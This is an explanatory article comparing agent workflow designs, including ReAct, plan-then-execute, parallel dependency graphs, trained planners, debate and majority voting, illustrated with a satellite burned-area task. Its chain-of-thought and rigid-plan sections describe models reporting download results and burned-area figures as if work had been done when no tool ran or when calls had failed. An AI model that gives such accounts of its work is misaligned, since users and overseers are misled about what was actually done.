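# Automatically Searched Agent Workflows Compared with Hand-Designed Ones on Tool-Use Tasks

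## What agent workflows are and how they are judged

An agent workflow is a fixed procedure for answering a question with a language model and outside tools. It sets in advance when the model reasons, when the system calls a tool and where each result goes next. People wrote the first workflows by hand, and many still do. Researchers have also built programs that search for good ones. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Madžar and Mekterović, 2026) classifies thirty-three methods that search for prompts, workflows or whole agent programs. Developers must now choose between writing a workflow, searching for one, and letting the model decide the steps as it goes.

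A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It only produces text, so it cannot by itself query an archive of satellite images or run a calculation on an image. Tool calls make these actions possible. The surrounding program gives the model a list of functions, or tools, each with a name, a short description and the arguments it takes. The model writes a request, such as the name of an image-download function with a place and a date. The program then runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. (The program can also make a call itself, without consulting the model.) The model may pick the wrong tool, or it may pick the right tool and pass it the wrong arguments, such as the wrong date. *ThinkGeo* (2025), a benchmark (a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts) for agents that work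 with satellite images, scores tool choice and arguments separately.

*AFLOW* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the workflow-search program AFlow, distinguishes a workflow, which makes several model calls in a predefined process, from an autonomous agent, which decides what to do next as it goes. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of workflow optimization, uses "workflow" for both. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing designs because it draws attention to how much of the procedure was fixed before the question arrived.

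### An example: measuring a burned area

Satellite images can show how much the burned area near a town grew between two dates, but only after some preparation. A raw image may sit a few pixels away from its true position on the map, and haze changes its colours, so two raw images can differ even where nothing burned. Measuring the burned area also requires a way to detect burned ground. Healthy plants reflect a lot of near-infrared light and little shortwave infrared, and burned ground does roughly the reverse. A common burn index subtracts the shortwave reading from the near-infrared one and divides by their sum, so it drops where vegetation has burned.

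| Tool | What it does | What must finish first |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch image | Downloads an image of the area for one date | Nothing, once the place and dates are known |
| Align image | Moves each pixel to its true map position | Fetch |
| Correct for atmosphere | Removes the effect of haze | Fetch |
| Compute burn index | Gives every pixel a burn value | Both corrections |
| Map the change | Marks newly burned ground and adds up its area | Burn index for both dates |
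| Write report | States the growth in words and figures | Change map |

The question is invented, but its structure is typical of the field. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a benchmark called GeoPlan-bench from graphs of this kind, in which an arrow runs from one tool to another if the first must finish before the second can start. These graphs don't fix the order of every step. The two corrections can run in either order, and the reference solutions in GeoPlan-bench list them both ways. Neither date's processing depends on the other's until the change map, so a system could process both images at once. Since the first four tools run once per date, the six tools make ten calls in total.

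A workflow that skips a step doesn't necessarily crash. If it leaves out the alignment, every later tool still runs and the report still comes out, but with a wrong figure.

### Nodes, edges and operators

In a workflow, a node is one step, and an edge links it to another step that uses its output or is triggered by it. For example, the burn-index calculation is a node, and an edge runs from it to the change map. Yue and colleagues use "node" in this broad sense, to include model calls, tool calls, document retrieval, code execution and checks. Zhang and colleagues use it more narrowly. A node in AFlow is a call to a language model, described by the model, its prompt, its output format and its temperature (a setting for how random the output is). The difference matters when reading claims about searched workflows, because a workflow with many nodes in the AFlow sense may call no outside tools.

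An operator is a ready-made group of nodes for a common job. For example, "review and revise" has a model criticize a draft and then rewrite it. Adding that operator to the end of the burned-area workflow could catch a report that gives the growth in the wrong units. With operators, a search program doesn't have to rediscover familiar techniques one node at a time.

One can draw a workflow as a graph, with boxes and arrows, or write it as code:

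```
place, dates = model("Find the town and the two dates.", question)
burn = []
for date in dates:
    image = fetch_image(place, date)
    image = correct_atmosphere(align(image))
    burn.append(burn_index(image))
change = map_change(burn[0], burn[1])
answer = write_report(change)
```

The two forms hold the same information here, but they differ once the procedure needs a condition or a loop. "If cloud covers more than half the image, try the next day, at most three times" takes a few lines of code, whereas a plain graph whose arrows never lead back has no natural way to express it. Zhang and colleagues chose code for AFlow's edges for this reason. But because code can express any procedure, the space that a search has to cover is practically unbounded, a tradeoff that Madžar and Mekterović treat as the central tension of the field. A restricted graph format rules out some good designs,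 but it also lets a program reject many broken ones with little computation before anything runs.

The written procedure can differ from what happens in a particular run. If the code above included the cloud rule, a run on a clear day would never execute that branch. Yue and colleagues therefore distinguish the reusable template, the graph that a particular run used, and the trace, which records that run's calls, results, retries and costs.

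### Who fixes the procedure, and when

A workflow's procedure can be set in advance by a person or a search program, or at run time by the model. In their survey, Yue and colleagues classify methods by when this happens. A method is static if its structure is settled before the system goes into use, and dynamic if some of the structure depends on the particular question or on what happens during the run. Hand-written and searched workflows are both static under this definition, so telling them apart also requires knowing whether a person or a search program set the procedure.

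A person who writes the burned-area workflow has to know that alignment comes before comparison. They write that knowledge directly into the code, which takes time, and any mistakes they make end up there too.

In workflow search, knowledge of what works comes from trial and error on example questions. An optimizer model proposes changes to the workflow, and an executor model carries out its steps. Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the optimizer and, among other executors, the cheaper GPT-4o mini. This pairing makes economic sense because the optimizer is needed only during the search, while the executor handles every question afterwards.

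The model itself can plan all the tool calls for a question before making the first one (pre-execution, in the survey's terms), or choose each call after seeing the result of the last (in-execution). A prewritten rule such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" doesn't make a workflow dynamic, because the branch existed before the run. A program trained months ago is still dynamic if it generates a new workflow for every question.

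Real systems mix these, which makes them hard to label. In plan-then-execute, a person fixes the outer procedure and the model chooses the tools. Similarly, a search may fix only a sequence of model calls, such as drafting a tool list, revising it and tidying the format, and leave the choice of tools to the executor. The sequence of model calls and the choice of tool calls can therefore come from different sources.

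Which arrangement should work better depends largely on how similar the questions are. Yue and colleagues conclude from the literature that a fixed template is often enough when the building blocks are few enough to search, the scoring is reliable, and the workload is repetitive, though they present this as a pattern across papers rather than a law. A fire agency that asks the burned-area question about the same region every week fits this pattern well. But if one town is always under cloud and needs radar images instead, a procedure with no radar branch will fail there every time, however carefully someone chose it.

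### The measures

Accuracy is the share of questions for which the final answer is right. A quantity like burned area counts as right if it falls within a tolerance, such as 5% of the reference figure. Accuracy is the measure that users care about, but it depends on both the procedure and the model. *RSure-Agent* (2026) lists published results on EarthBench, a benchmark of satellite-data analysis, in which the same agent design, Earth-Agent, scores 45.3% with GPT-4o and 65.6% with GPT-5. Comparing two designs that run on different models therefore shows very little about the designs.

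Other measures are based on the tools a system chose rather than its answer. Precision is the share of the chosen tools that are in the reference solution. Recall is the share of the reference tools that the system chose. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Suppose a system chooses five tools for the burned-area question: fetch image, correct for atmosphere, map the change, write report, and web search. Four of them are in the six-tool reference, so precision is 4/5, or 0.80, and recall is 4/6, or 0.67. F1 is 0.73.

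Li and colleagues use a variant that counts only "key" tools, as chosen by a language model judge. If the judge marks fetching, the burn index and the change map as key in the reference, the system has two of the three, so key recall is 0.67. For key precision, the judge picks the key tools from the system's own list, and the score is the share of those that appear anywhere in the reference. If the judge picks fetching and the change map, the pointless web search is no longer counted, so key precision is 1.0 and F1 rises to 0.80. The plan is no better than before, because it still has no burn index and couldn't measure a burned area.

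(Benchmarks often compute F1 task by task and then average. The printed F1 can then come out below what a reader would calculate from the printed average precision and recall.)

Good tool choice doesn't guarantee a good answer either, so tool-choice F1 is best read as a check on planning. In *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a spatial-analysis benchmark that does run the tools, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o scored above 83% on tool-choice F1 when they had to write the full plan first. But their final output was very poor, because small errors in the plan, such as a wrong file path or coordinate system, made the whole run fail.

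Cost per query is the money, tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill), model and tool calls, or waiting time needed to answer one question. Yue and colleagues want papers to report these measures alongside accuracy, and say that cost per success is often more informative. A workflow that costs 2 cents per question and gets 60% right costs about 3.3 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 5 cents and gets 75% right costs about 6.7 cents. Whether the extra accuracy is worth twice the cost per correct answer depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. The one-time cost of searching for a workflow is counted separately.

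Finally, the same workflow can give different results on the same question, because a model's output is partly random. The coefficient of variation measures this spread as the standard deviation of the results from several runs divided by their mean. If five runs put the growth at 380, 390, 400, 410 and 420 hectares, the mean is 400, the standard deviation is about 16, and the coefficient is about 4%. Because it is a ratio, it can be used to compare the spread in hectares with the spread in cost or number of tool calls. It becomes erratic when the mean is close to zero. It also measures only consistency, so a workflow that skips the alignment step and reports the same wrong figure five times has a coefficient of zero.

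### Separate examples for choosing and for measuring

When a search program picks the highest-scoring of many candidate workflows, the winner's score is usually higher than its long-run accuracy. Suppose a program tries twenty workflows, each of which would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, and scores each one on 50 example questions. Luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 7 points. If that luck is independent across candidates, the best of the twenty will on average score around 73%. The program has selected the luckiest candidate, which will fall back to 60% on new questions.

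The remedy is to choose among workflows using a validation set and to keep a separate test set only for measuring the chosen one. Zhang and colleagues put 20% of each dataset into validation and 80% into testing. Li and colleagues kept almost the same proportions when they tried AFlow on satellite tasks. They used 248 of GeoPlan-bench's 1,244 tasks for the search and tested every design on the other 996. This separation matters a great deal in this field because search methods mostly rank candidates by validation accuracy, as Madžar and Mekterović note. The two researchers list overfitting to the validation examples among the open problems.

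Tuning a workflow by hand can cause the same problem. An engineer who rewrites a prompt fifteen times and checks the test score after each attempt has run a small search on the test set. Even an untouched test set only measures performance on questions like the ones in it. If every example came from regions with clear skies, a high score gives little reason to trust the workflow on the town under permanent cloud.

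## Writing a pipeline by hand: reasoning, acting step by step, and planning first

A developer who writes a workflow for a single model usually starts from a known pattern. With chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning and then answers. With ReAct, it alternates between a thought and a tool call. With plan-then-execute, it lists all the tool calls before the program runs any of them. These patterns date from 2022 and 2023, when most models had little training in using tools and the prompt had to supply the procedure. Some weaknesses researchers found then may be milder in newer models.

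We can apply each pattern to the burned-area question. To keep the logs short, we assume the archive supplies images already aligned and corrected, and the model writes the report without calling a tool. That leaves five tool calls: two to fetch an image for each date, two to compute a burn index for each image, and one to map the change.

### Chain-of-thought

1. The program sends the question with an instruction to reason step by step, sometimes with a worked example.
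2. The model writes its reasoning and its answer in one call.
3. The program extracts the answer.

This procedure doesn't run any tools. Given the burned-area question, a model may output a correct explanation of how to compare near-infrared and shortwave readings for July and August, followed by a claim that the burned area grew by about 400 hectares. That figure isn't based on any image. Because the reasoning can read like an account of finished work, readers can't tell from the text alone that no tool ran. They can tell from the log, which contains no download call even though the text mentions a download.

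In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how often chain-of-thought answers contain invented facts or reasoning. They hand-labelled 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Google's PaLM model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the wrong answers, and 14% of the right answers also relied on them.

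Chain-of-thought can also produce a list of tools for the program to run afterwards. Li and colleagues used it this way on GeoPlan-bench, asking for a thought and a tool name on each line. For a question about coastal erosion, the third entry was the sentence "I will download the dataset for analysis", which is not the name of any tool. A program that skipped this entry would then run the statistics without the dataset.

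A single model call is hard to beat when a question needs no outside information. In *ReWOO*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a thousand grade-school maths problems. Chain-of-thought prompting, which takes a single call, scored about five points higher than either of the tool-using designs they tried and used less than half as many tokens.

### ReAct

ReAct puts the model in a loop and shows it the result of each tool call before it chooses the next one.

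```
history = [instructions, tool_list, question]
for step in range(max_steps):
    thought, action = model(history)
    if action.name == "finish":
        return action.answer
    result = run_tool(action)
    history += [thought, action, result]
return "no answer within the step limit"
```

Yao and colleagues describe a thought as another kind of action. A tool call changes or queries the outside world and returns a result, whereas a thought only adds text to the history, where it can influence later choices. They required a thought before every action on question-answering tasks, but let the model decide when to write one on longer tasks, such as text games.

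For the burned-area question, the model first fetches the July image and then the August image. If the August result shows that cloud covers 80% of the scene, the model can note this in its next thought and ask for the following day's image instead. The main attraction of ReAct is that the model can make this change without anyone having foreseen the cloud.

In the same hand-labelled study, reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's wrong answers, against 16% for chain-of-thought. These included cases where ReAct got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's wrong answers came from searches that returned nothing useful. None came from invented facts, so the tools fixed the main weakness of chain-of-thought. But the two patterns had similar accuracy, with chain-of-thought slightly ahead on HotpotQA and ReAct ahead on a fact-checking task.

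Xu and colleagues read 100 failed ReAct runs and saw a common form of the loop. When one tool failed, the model tried a second, and when that failed too, it went back to the first, alternating until the text filled its 4,096-token limit. In *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) found that ReAct also often made the opposite mistake, stopping early and answering from partial results. In the burned-area log, this would mean writing the report after only one burn index.

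An agent can also wander without getting stuck in a loop. One GeoPlan-bench question asks how far the shoreline of Mykonos retreated between January 2021 and January 2022. Li and colleagues print a ReAct run with two image downloads, four ship detections, three building detections and another ship detection. It never locates the water's edge. A repeated tool name doesn't prove there is a loop, since the two downloads may well be correct for a question that compares two dates. A useful log therefore also records the arguments, because calling the same tool again is progress if the date is new but usually isn't if the date is the same.

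The prompt in that experiment had told the model to avoid repeating calls. The model also had to imagine the tools' results, so no real error message could correct it. Kim and colleagues tried a similar fix with GPT-3.5. Their extra instructions against repetition and early stopping raised ReAct's accuracy by about one point on one task and four on another, but didn't eliminate either behaviour. Limits in the program are more dependable, because the program can refuse an identical call and stop after a set number of steps. Yao and colleagues stopped at seven steps on HotpotQA, after finding that seven-step runs made up less than 1% of the correct ones. They then switched to a majority vote over several chains of thought.

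Alternating thoughts and actions may not be what made ReAct work. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on AlfWorld, a text game in which the player does household tasks. Performance depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could reduce performance. A developer whose prompt contains three worked examples about fires should therefore test it on floods before assuming that the loop will work there too.

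### Plan-then-execute

The idea of planning first also began without tools. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (2023) introduced a prompt that has the model divide a problem into subtasks and then work through them, which beat earlier prompts without worked examples on reasoning problems. With tools, the program takes over the middle of the job:

1. The model reads the question and the tool list, and writes a plan.
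2. The program runs the tool calls in the plan.
3. The model reads the results and writes the answer.

The simplest version is a rigid plan, in which the model fixes every argument in advance:

```
fetch_image(town, "1 July")
fetch_image(town, "1 August")
burn_index("july.tif")
burn_index("august.tif")
map_change("july_burn.tif", "august_burn.tif")
```

Here the model has had to guess the file names. If the archive saves the first image under another name, the third call fails. A program that doesn't check for errors continues anyway, and the log then has errors on lines three and five, followed by a report written as if nothing had failed. Worse, a file called "july.tif" might be left over from an earlier question, in which case every line succeeds but the answer is about the wrong town. In GeoAgentBench, wrong file paths were among the errors that made such plans fail.

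#### Placeholders for later results

ReWOO, the system that Xu and colleagues built, lets the plan refer to results that don't exist yet:

```
E1 = fetch_image(town, "1 July")
E2 = fetch_image(town, "1 August")
E3 = burn_index(E1)
E4 = burn_index(E2)
E5 = map_change(E3, E4)
```

When the program reaches the third line, it replaces E1 with what the first tool call returned, so the model no longer needs to guess file names. The model writes the plan in one call and reads all the evidence in a second call, however many tools run in between.

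This saves many tokens, because a ReAct loop sends the whole history back to the model at every turn. Let B be the length of the fixed part of the prompt (instructions, worked examples and question), and let each step add m tokens. With n tool calls, ReAct makes n + 1 model calls. The model rereads the first step n times, the second n − 1 times, and so on, so the total input is

(n + 1)B + m × n(n + 1)/2.

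ReWOO needs at most about 2B + nm input tokens. If B is 1,000 and m is 300, five tool calls use 10,500 input tokens with ReAct and 3,500 with ReWOO. Ten calls use 27,500 with ReAct and 5,000 with ReWOO. On HotpotQA, Xu and colleagues measured an average of 9,795 tokens per question for ReAct and 1,986 for ReWOO. On another benchmark, where the runs and prompts were short, ReWOO saved only about a quarter of the tokens. The difference in cost would also be smaller with a provider that charges less for text it has already processed.

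ReWOO scored higher than ReAct on all six public benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 7.2 points. This accuracy result is more surprising, since one would expect a model that receives each result before choosing its next step to choose better. The hand-labelled failures suggest that a long history of failed searches distracted GPT-3.5 from the question. Bad reasoning appeared in 76 of ReAct's 100 failures and 51 of ReWOO's, and ReAct ran out of context space in 18 cases while ReWOO never did.

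ReWOO can't detect when a result is useless. In one example, the plan was to search Wikipedia for a person and then extract the person's age from the page, but the page didn't give it. In the burned-area plan, E2 could be an image completely covered by cloud. The program would still pass it along, and the change map would compare burned ground with cloud.

Xu and colleagues also made every tool return a message saying it had found no evidence. ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They count ReWOO's smaller drop as robustness. That may be right for trivia, because some of the answers are in the model's training data. But the training data won't include how much land burned near a particular town last month, so an answer after five failed calls would be a guess. The program should check for failed steps before it requests a report.

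#### A dependency graph run in parallel

The placeholders also show which calls have to wait for others. LLMCompiler, the system that Kim and colleagues describe, uses this information to save time:

1. The model writes a plan with placeholders, as in ReWOO.
2. The program starts every call whose inputs are ready.
3. Whenever a call finishes, the program fills in its result and starts any calls that this has freed.
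4. The model reads the results and answers.

For the burned-area question, the program runs the two fetches together, then computes the two burn indices together, then makes the change map, so five calls take three rounds. The program can also start fetching while the model is still writing the rest of the plan, which made the system up to 1.3 times faster in tests.

Running calls in parallel adds a kind of failure that running them in sequence doesn't have. If the plan leaves out a dependency, for example by giving the change map a file name instead of E4, the program may start that call too early. All the calls still appear in the log, and the mistake is visible only in their start and finish times.

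#### A plan revised during execution

A program can also send the results back to the model and ask for a new plan. If August is cloudy, the model can replace only E2 with a fetch for the next day and keep the rest of the plan. Kim and colleagues recommend replanning only for complicated branches. A simple rule, such as trying the next day if there is too much cloud, can go into ordinary code.

Some tasks require revising the plan along the way. In an AlfWorld example from Xu and colleagues, the player must put a vase in a safe, in a room with twelve shelves, five drawers and four cabinets. A model that plans everything first doesn't know where the vase is, so it has to plan a search of every possible place. It is far more natural to look in one place and then decide where to look next.

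Revision works only if something triggers it. Errors are easy to catch, but a tool can also return a clear image of the wrong valley without reporting an error. The program therefore has to check the content of results, such as the cloud cover and the coordinates. It also has to limit how many times the model may replan.

### Counting calls and waiting time

The table compares the patterns on the five-call version of the burned-area question when nothing goes wrong. The times assume 3 seconds for each model call and 4 for each tool call.

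| Procedure | Model calls | Rounds of tool calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 1 | 0 | 3 s |
| ReAct, one tool call per turn | 6 | 5 | 38 s |
| Rigid plan | 2 | 5 | 26 s |
| Plan with placeholders | 2 | 5 | 26 s |
| Dependency graph run in parallel | 2 | 3 | 18 s |
| Parallel plan, reviewed after every round | 4 | 3 | 24 s |

If one image is cloudy, the ReAct run needs an extra model call and an extra tool call, and takes 45 seconds in total. A parallel plan that the model revises only after a failure needs the same two extra calls and takes 25 seconds.

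These counts depend on the implementation. In Li and colleagues' version of ReAct, the model writes the thought in one call and chooses the action in another, which doubles the six calls to twelve. In late 2023, OpenAI introduced a feature that can reduce the count by letting a model request several tool calls in one turn. A ReAct loop with that feature can fetch both images at once and needs four model calls here, the same as the plan with regular reviews.

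How much planning first saves depends on the task. Kim and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct on HotpotQA questions that need two independent searches, and the average time fell from 7.1 to 4.0 seconds. On film recommendations, which need eight independent searches, it fell from 20.5 to 5.5 seconds, and the cost per thousand questions fell from about $20 to $3. Planning first can also be slower. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, LLMCompiler took 10.5 seconds with GPT-3.5, while ReAct took 6.0 because it tended to buy after looking at too few products. LLMCompiler opened every search result and succeeded more than twice as often.

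### Choosing between them

Planning first suits tasks with predictable steps. If every question needs the same five calls, the developer can write the plan as code once, and the model only has to extract the town and dates and write up the result. Having a model write the plan makes sense when the steps differ between questions but can be worked out from each question alone.

Developers often choose ReAct because later calls depend on earlier results, but this is a good reason only for some kinds of dependence. The burn index is calculated from the image in the same way whatever the image looks like, so a plan can use a placeholder for it. Choosing between an optical image and a radar image depends on how cloudy the first one was, so either the model must see the result or someone must have written the rule in advance. Often only one or two arguments in the tool list are of this second kind.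 Developers can mark them and use a plan with a review at those points instead of a review after every call.

Planning first also helps when a person must approve tool calls. Xu and colleagues gave ReWOO tools for sending email and trading stocks, among others, and a person may well want to see such calls before they run. A plan shows the reviewer all the calls together, whereas with ReAct the reviewer can only approve each call as it comes, without knowing what will follow. But a plan with placeholders may contain a line like "email E5 to the mayor", which nobody can judge until E5 exists. Calls with serious consequences therefore need a second check when their arguments are known, and a revised plan needs fresh approval.

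A short tool list helps with any of these patterns. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of tools on HotpotQA, accuracy tended to fall for both ReAct and ReWOO. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools but wrongly with seven. In 17 of them, the model had misused a tool, for example by looking up a celebrity on the restaurant-review site Yelp.

### After models learned to reason and call tools

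In *Beyond Pipelines*, Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a move from systems in which outside code and prompts steer the model to "model-native" systems, in which the model has learned in training to plan and call tools itself. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 for reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's K2 for tool use.

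The original ReAct experiments gave an early sign of this. On the two smaller versions of PaLM, prompting with ReAct gave the worst results of four methods. Yao and colleagues then trained those models on 3,000 successful runs, and ReAct became the best of the four. After this training, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model. The small models were apparently capable of working this way but couldn't learn to do it from a few examples in a prompt.

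The outer loop of ReAct is still needed after this change, because a program has to run the tools and return the results. The rest of the scaffolding (the instruction to write a thought, the worked examples, and the separate planner) may become unnecessary.

#### Does a separate planner still help?

*In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on planners. Its system, AgentFlow, divides the ReAct loop among four modules. On each turn, a planner picks a sub-goal and a tool, an executor makes the call, and a verifier decides whether the system has enough information to answer. Once it does, a generator writes the answer. All four modules are copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, so five tool calls take sixteen model calls, compared with six in plain ReAct.

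The researchers kept three modules fixed and changed only the planner. The averages below cover six benchmarks of search, general assistance and mathematics.

| Planner | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as released | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o as released | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained to imitate GPT-4o's runs | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning | 55.7% |

A much larger planner helped a little, but training the small one inside the system helped three times as much. During training, the whole system attempts each question eight times, and a language model judge scores each final answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The method subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.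 Every decision the planner made in an attempt receives that attempt's number, and training makes decisions with positive numbers more likely. A wasted call in a successful attempt gets the same credit as the call that found the answer, but over many questions the useful calls should appear in successful attempts more often. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the scores are equal, so the question provides no training signal.

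The planner's tool use changed in ways that would be hard to write into a prompt. On medical questions, Google searches fell from 66% of its tool calls to 11%, and Wikipedia searches rose from none to 60%. On questions that needed broad factual knowledge, it used Google more.

The collapse after imitation suggests that training a planner to copy a better model's logs is risky. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training objective, which rewards matching GPT-4o's text token by token but doesn't train the planner to recover when its own calls go wrong. They didn't test that explanation separately.

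A separate planner helped much less without the training. The untrained AgentFlow averaged 47.2% on four search benchmarks, compared with 39.0% for the best single model trained to call tools. But it trailed the best such models on mathematics (31.7% against 37.0%), science and general assistance. After training, AgentFlow led in all four areas. Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of a separate planner, because the single models had their own training data and mostly specialized in either search or code. The missing comparison is with a single Qwen model that has the same tools, questions and rewards but isn't divided into modules.

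More recent work builds planning into a single model. *Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) describes a workflow that again uses a revised dependency graph: a model splits a research question into subtasks, runs the ready ones in parallel and revises the plan at regular intervals. The team used two stronger models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5, to produce example runs with the workflow. For questions with several successful runs, they kept only the shortest. They then trained one model on the examples and improved it with reinforcement learning. Imitation was a useful first stage here, so AgentFlow's collapse doesn't show that imitation always does harm.

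On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the trained model was more accurate than an earlier search agent, MiroThinker-v1.0, and took 70.7% fewer steps. The two agents differ in training as well as procedure, so these gains can't all be attributed to the parallel plan. But the hand-written pattern was still useful after models learned to call tools, because it generated the runs used to train the model.

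Neither study shows whether an instruction to reason step by step still helps a model already trained to reason. Finding out would require running the same model with and without the instruction. A developer can do this easily by deleting the instruction and the worked thoughts, keeping the tool descriptions and the step limit, and scoring both versions on the validation set.

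## Adding more agents: debate compared with majority voting

A developer can also run a model several times on the same question and combine the results. In majority voting, the runs are independent, and a program counts their answers. In debate, each run receives the others' answers and may change its own. Papers call each run an agent, even when every run uses the same model and prompt. A debate starts with the same independent answers that a vote would count, so the main question is whether the discussion improves the result enough to justify the extra model calls.

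### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced the usual form of voting:

1. The program sends the same chain-of-thought prompt n times, with some randomness so that the reasoning varies.
2. It extracts the final answer from each response.
3. It returns the most common answer.

Majority voting over n answers takes n model calls, which can all run at once. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that many workflows produced by search programs do little more than this.

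Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether the burned area grew, and each sample is right with probability 0.6. If the samples are independent, the chance that at least three of five are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If each sample is right 60% of the time, voting over five samples raises accuracy to about 68%, and voting over fifteen would raise it to 79%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, voting over five lowers accuracy to 32%. Voting can work better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong answers can differ from one another. If no two wrong samples match, two correct ones are enough to win, and at 40% accuracy per sample, at least two of the five are correct 66% of the time.

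These figures assume that the samples' errors are independent. A model could average 60% by being right every time on 60% of questions and wrong every time on the rest. Its five samples would always agree, so voting would gain nothing. If the samples are all right or all wrong together on half the questions and independent on the other half, the vote scores about 64%, which is half the gain. Real samples come from the same model and prompt, so they share many errors. A model that has learned the burn index with its sign reversed will probably get the direction of change wrong in all five samples, and taking fifty samples wouldn't help.

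### Debate

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the version that most later studies test:

1. Each agent answers the question independently and explains its reasoning.
2. The program copies each agent's response into the other agents' prompts.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer, using the other responses as advice.
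4. The program repeats the exchange and revision for a set number of rounds.
5. If the agents still disagree, the program takes a majority vote on their last answers.

Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round. Some later papers don't count the independent answers as a round, so their "two rounds" means three answers from each agent.

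With n agents and r rounds, debate takes n × r model calls. The amount of text grows faster than the number of calls, because from the second round on each agent also reads n − 1 responses. If the prompt has p tokens and each response has a tokens, the total is

nr(p + a) + n(n − 1)(r − 1)a.

This formula, from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) in *PACE*, assumes that agents read only the latest round. The table uses a 200-token prompt and 300-token responses.

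| Procedure | Model calls | Calls in sequence | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 1 | 500 |
| Vote among 5 | 5 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Debate, 5 agents, 2 rounds | 10 | 2 | 11,000 |
| Debate, 5 agents, 3 rounds | 15 | 3 | 19,500 |
| Debate, 10 agents, 3 rounds | 30 | 3 | 69,000 |

The tokens used in three rounds of debate among five agents would be enough for 39 independent samples. On the two-answer question above, a majority vote among 39 truly independent samples would be right about 90% of the time. Du and colleagues reduced how much each agent had to read by having a model first summarize the other agents' responses, which also improved the results.

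Unlike a majority vote, debate can reach an answer that no agent gave at first. Du and colleagues show examples of maths problems that every agent initially got wrong but the group eventually got right. With GPT-3.5, debate scored 82% on arithmetic, compared with 69% for a majority vote. On grade-school maths the scores were 85% and 81%, but with only a hundred problems that gap could be chance. Two rounds of debate also take twice as many model calls as a vote among the same agents.

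### Tests of discussion against voting

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran five agents on seven benchmarks and recorded the majority vote on their independent answers before any discussion. The table shows average accuracy for debates in which every agent reads all the others' responses.

| Procedure | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
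| Debate, two rounds of revision | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds of revision | 70.5% | 67.6% |

With Qwen, majority voting's overall lead over debate comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. Du and colleagues found that debate did better than voting on arithmetic with GPT-3.5. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73% with Qwen. With Llama, voting leads by about 2.5 points even when arithmetic is excluded.

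Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of persuasion. They represent each agent's leanings as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and every answer the agent reads adds one to a count. Suppose every agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On average, 60% of the answers an agent reads are then correct, so its own chance still averages 60% after it adds them. One debate may drift towards the truth and another away from it, but there is no overall tendency to improve. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)

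The model depends on the assumption that a correct answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Supporters of debate expect good arguments to win more often, which would raise accuracy with each round. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed almost flat, which fits the model. If individual accuracy stays flat while the agents become more alike, the final vote becomes less accurate. Five agents that are each right 60% of the time reach 68% by majority vote if their errors are independent, but only 60% if they all adopt the same answer.

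Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with majority voting and measured the tokens each used, running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Five agents debating for three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question and scored 56.7%. A vote among 16 samples used 13,982 tokens and scored 58.1%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points worse for debate to 3.5 points better, so the test rules out a large benefit from debate but doesn't show that debate is worse than voting.

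The same study included a placebo debate, which replaced every message from another agent with one about a different question, adjusted to the same length. It scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real debate, so what the other agents wrote made little difference on these questions.

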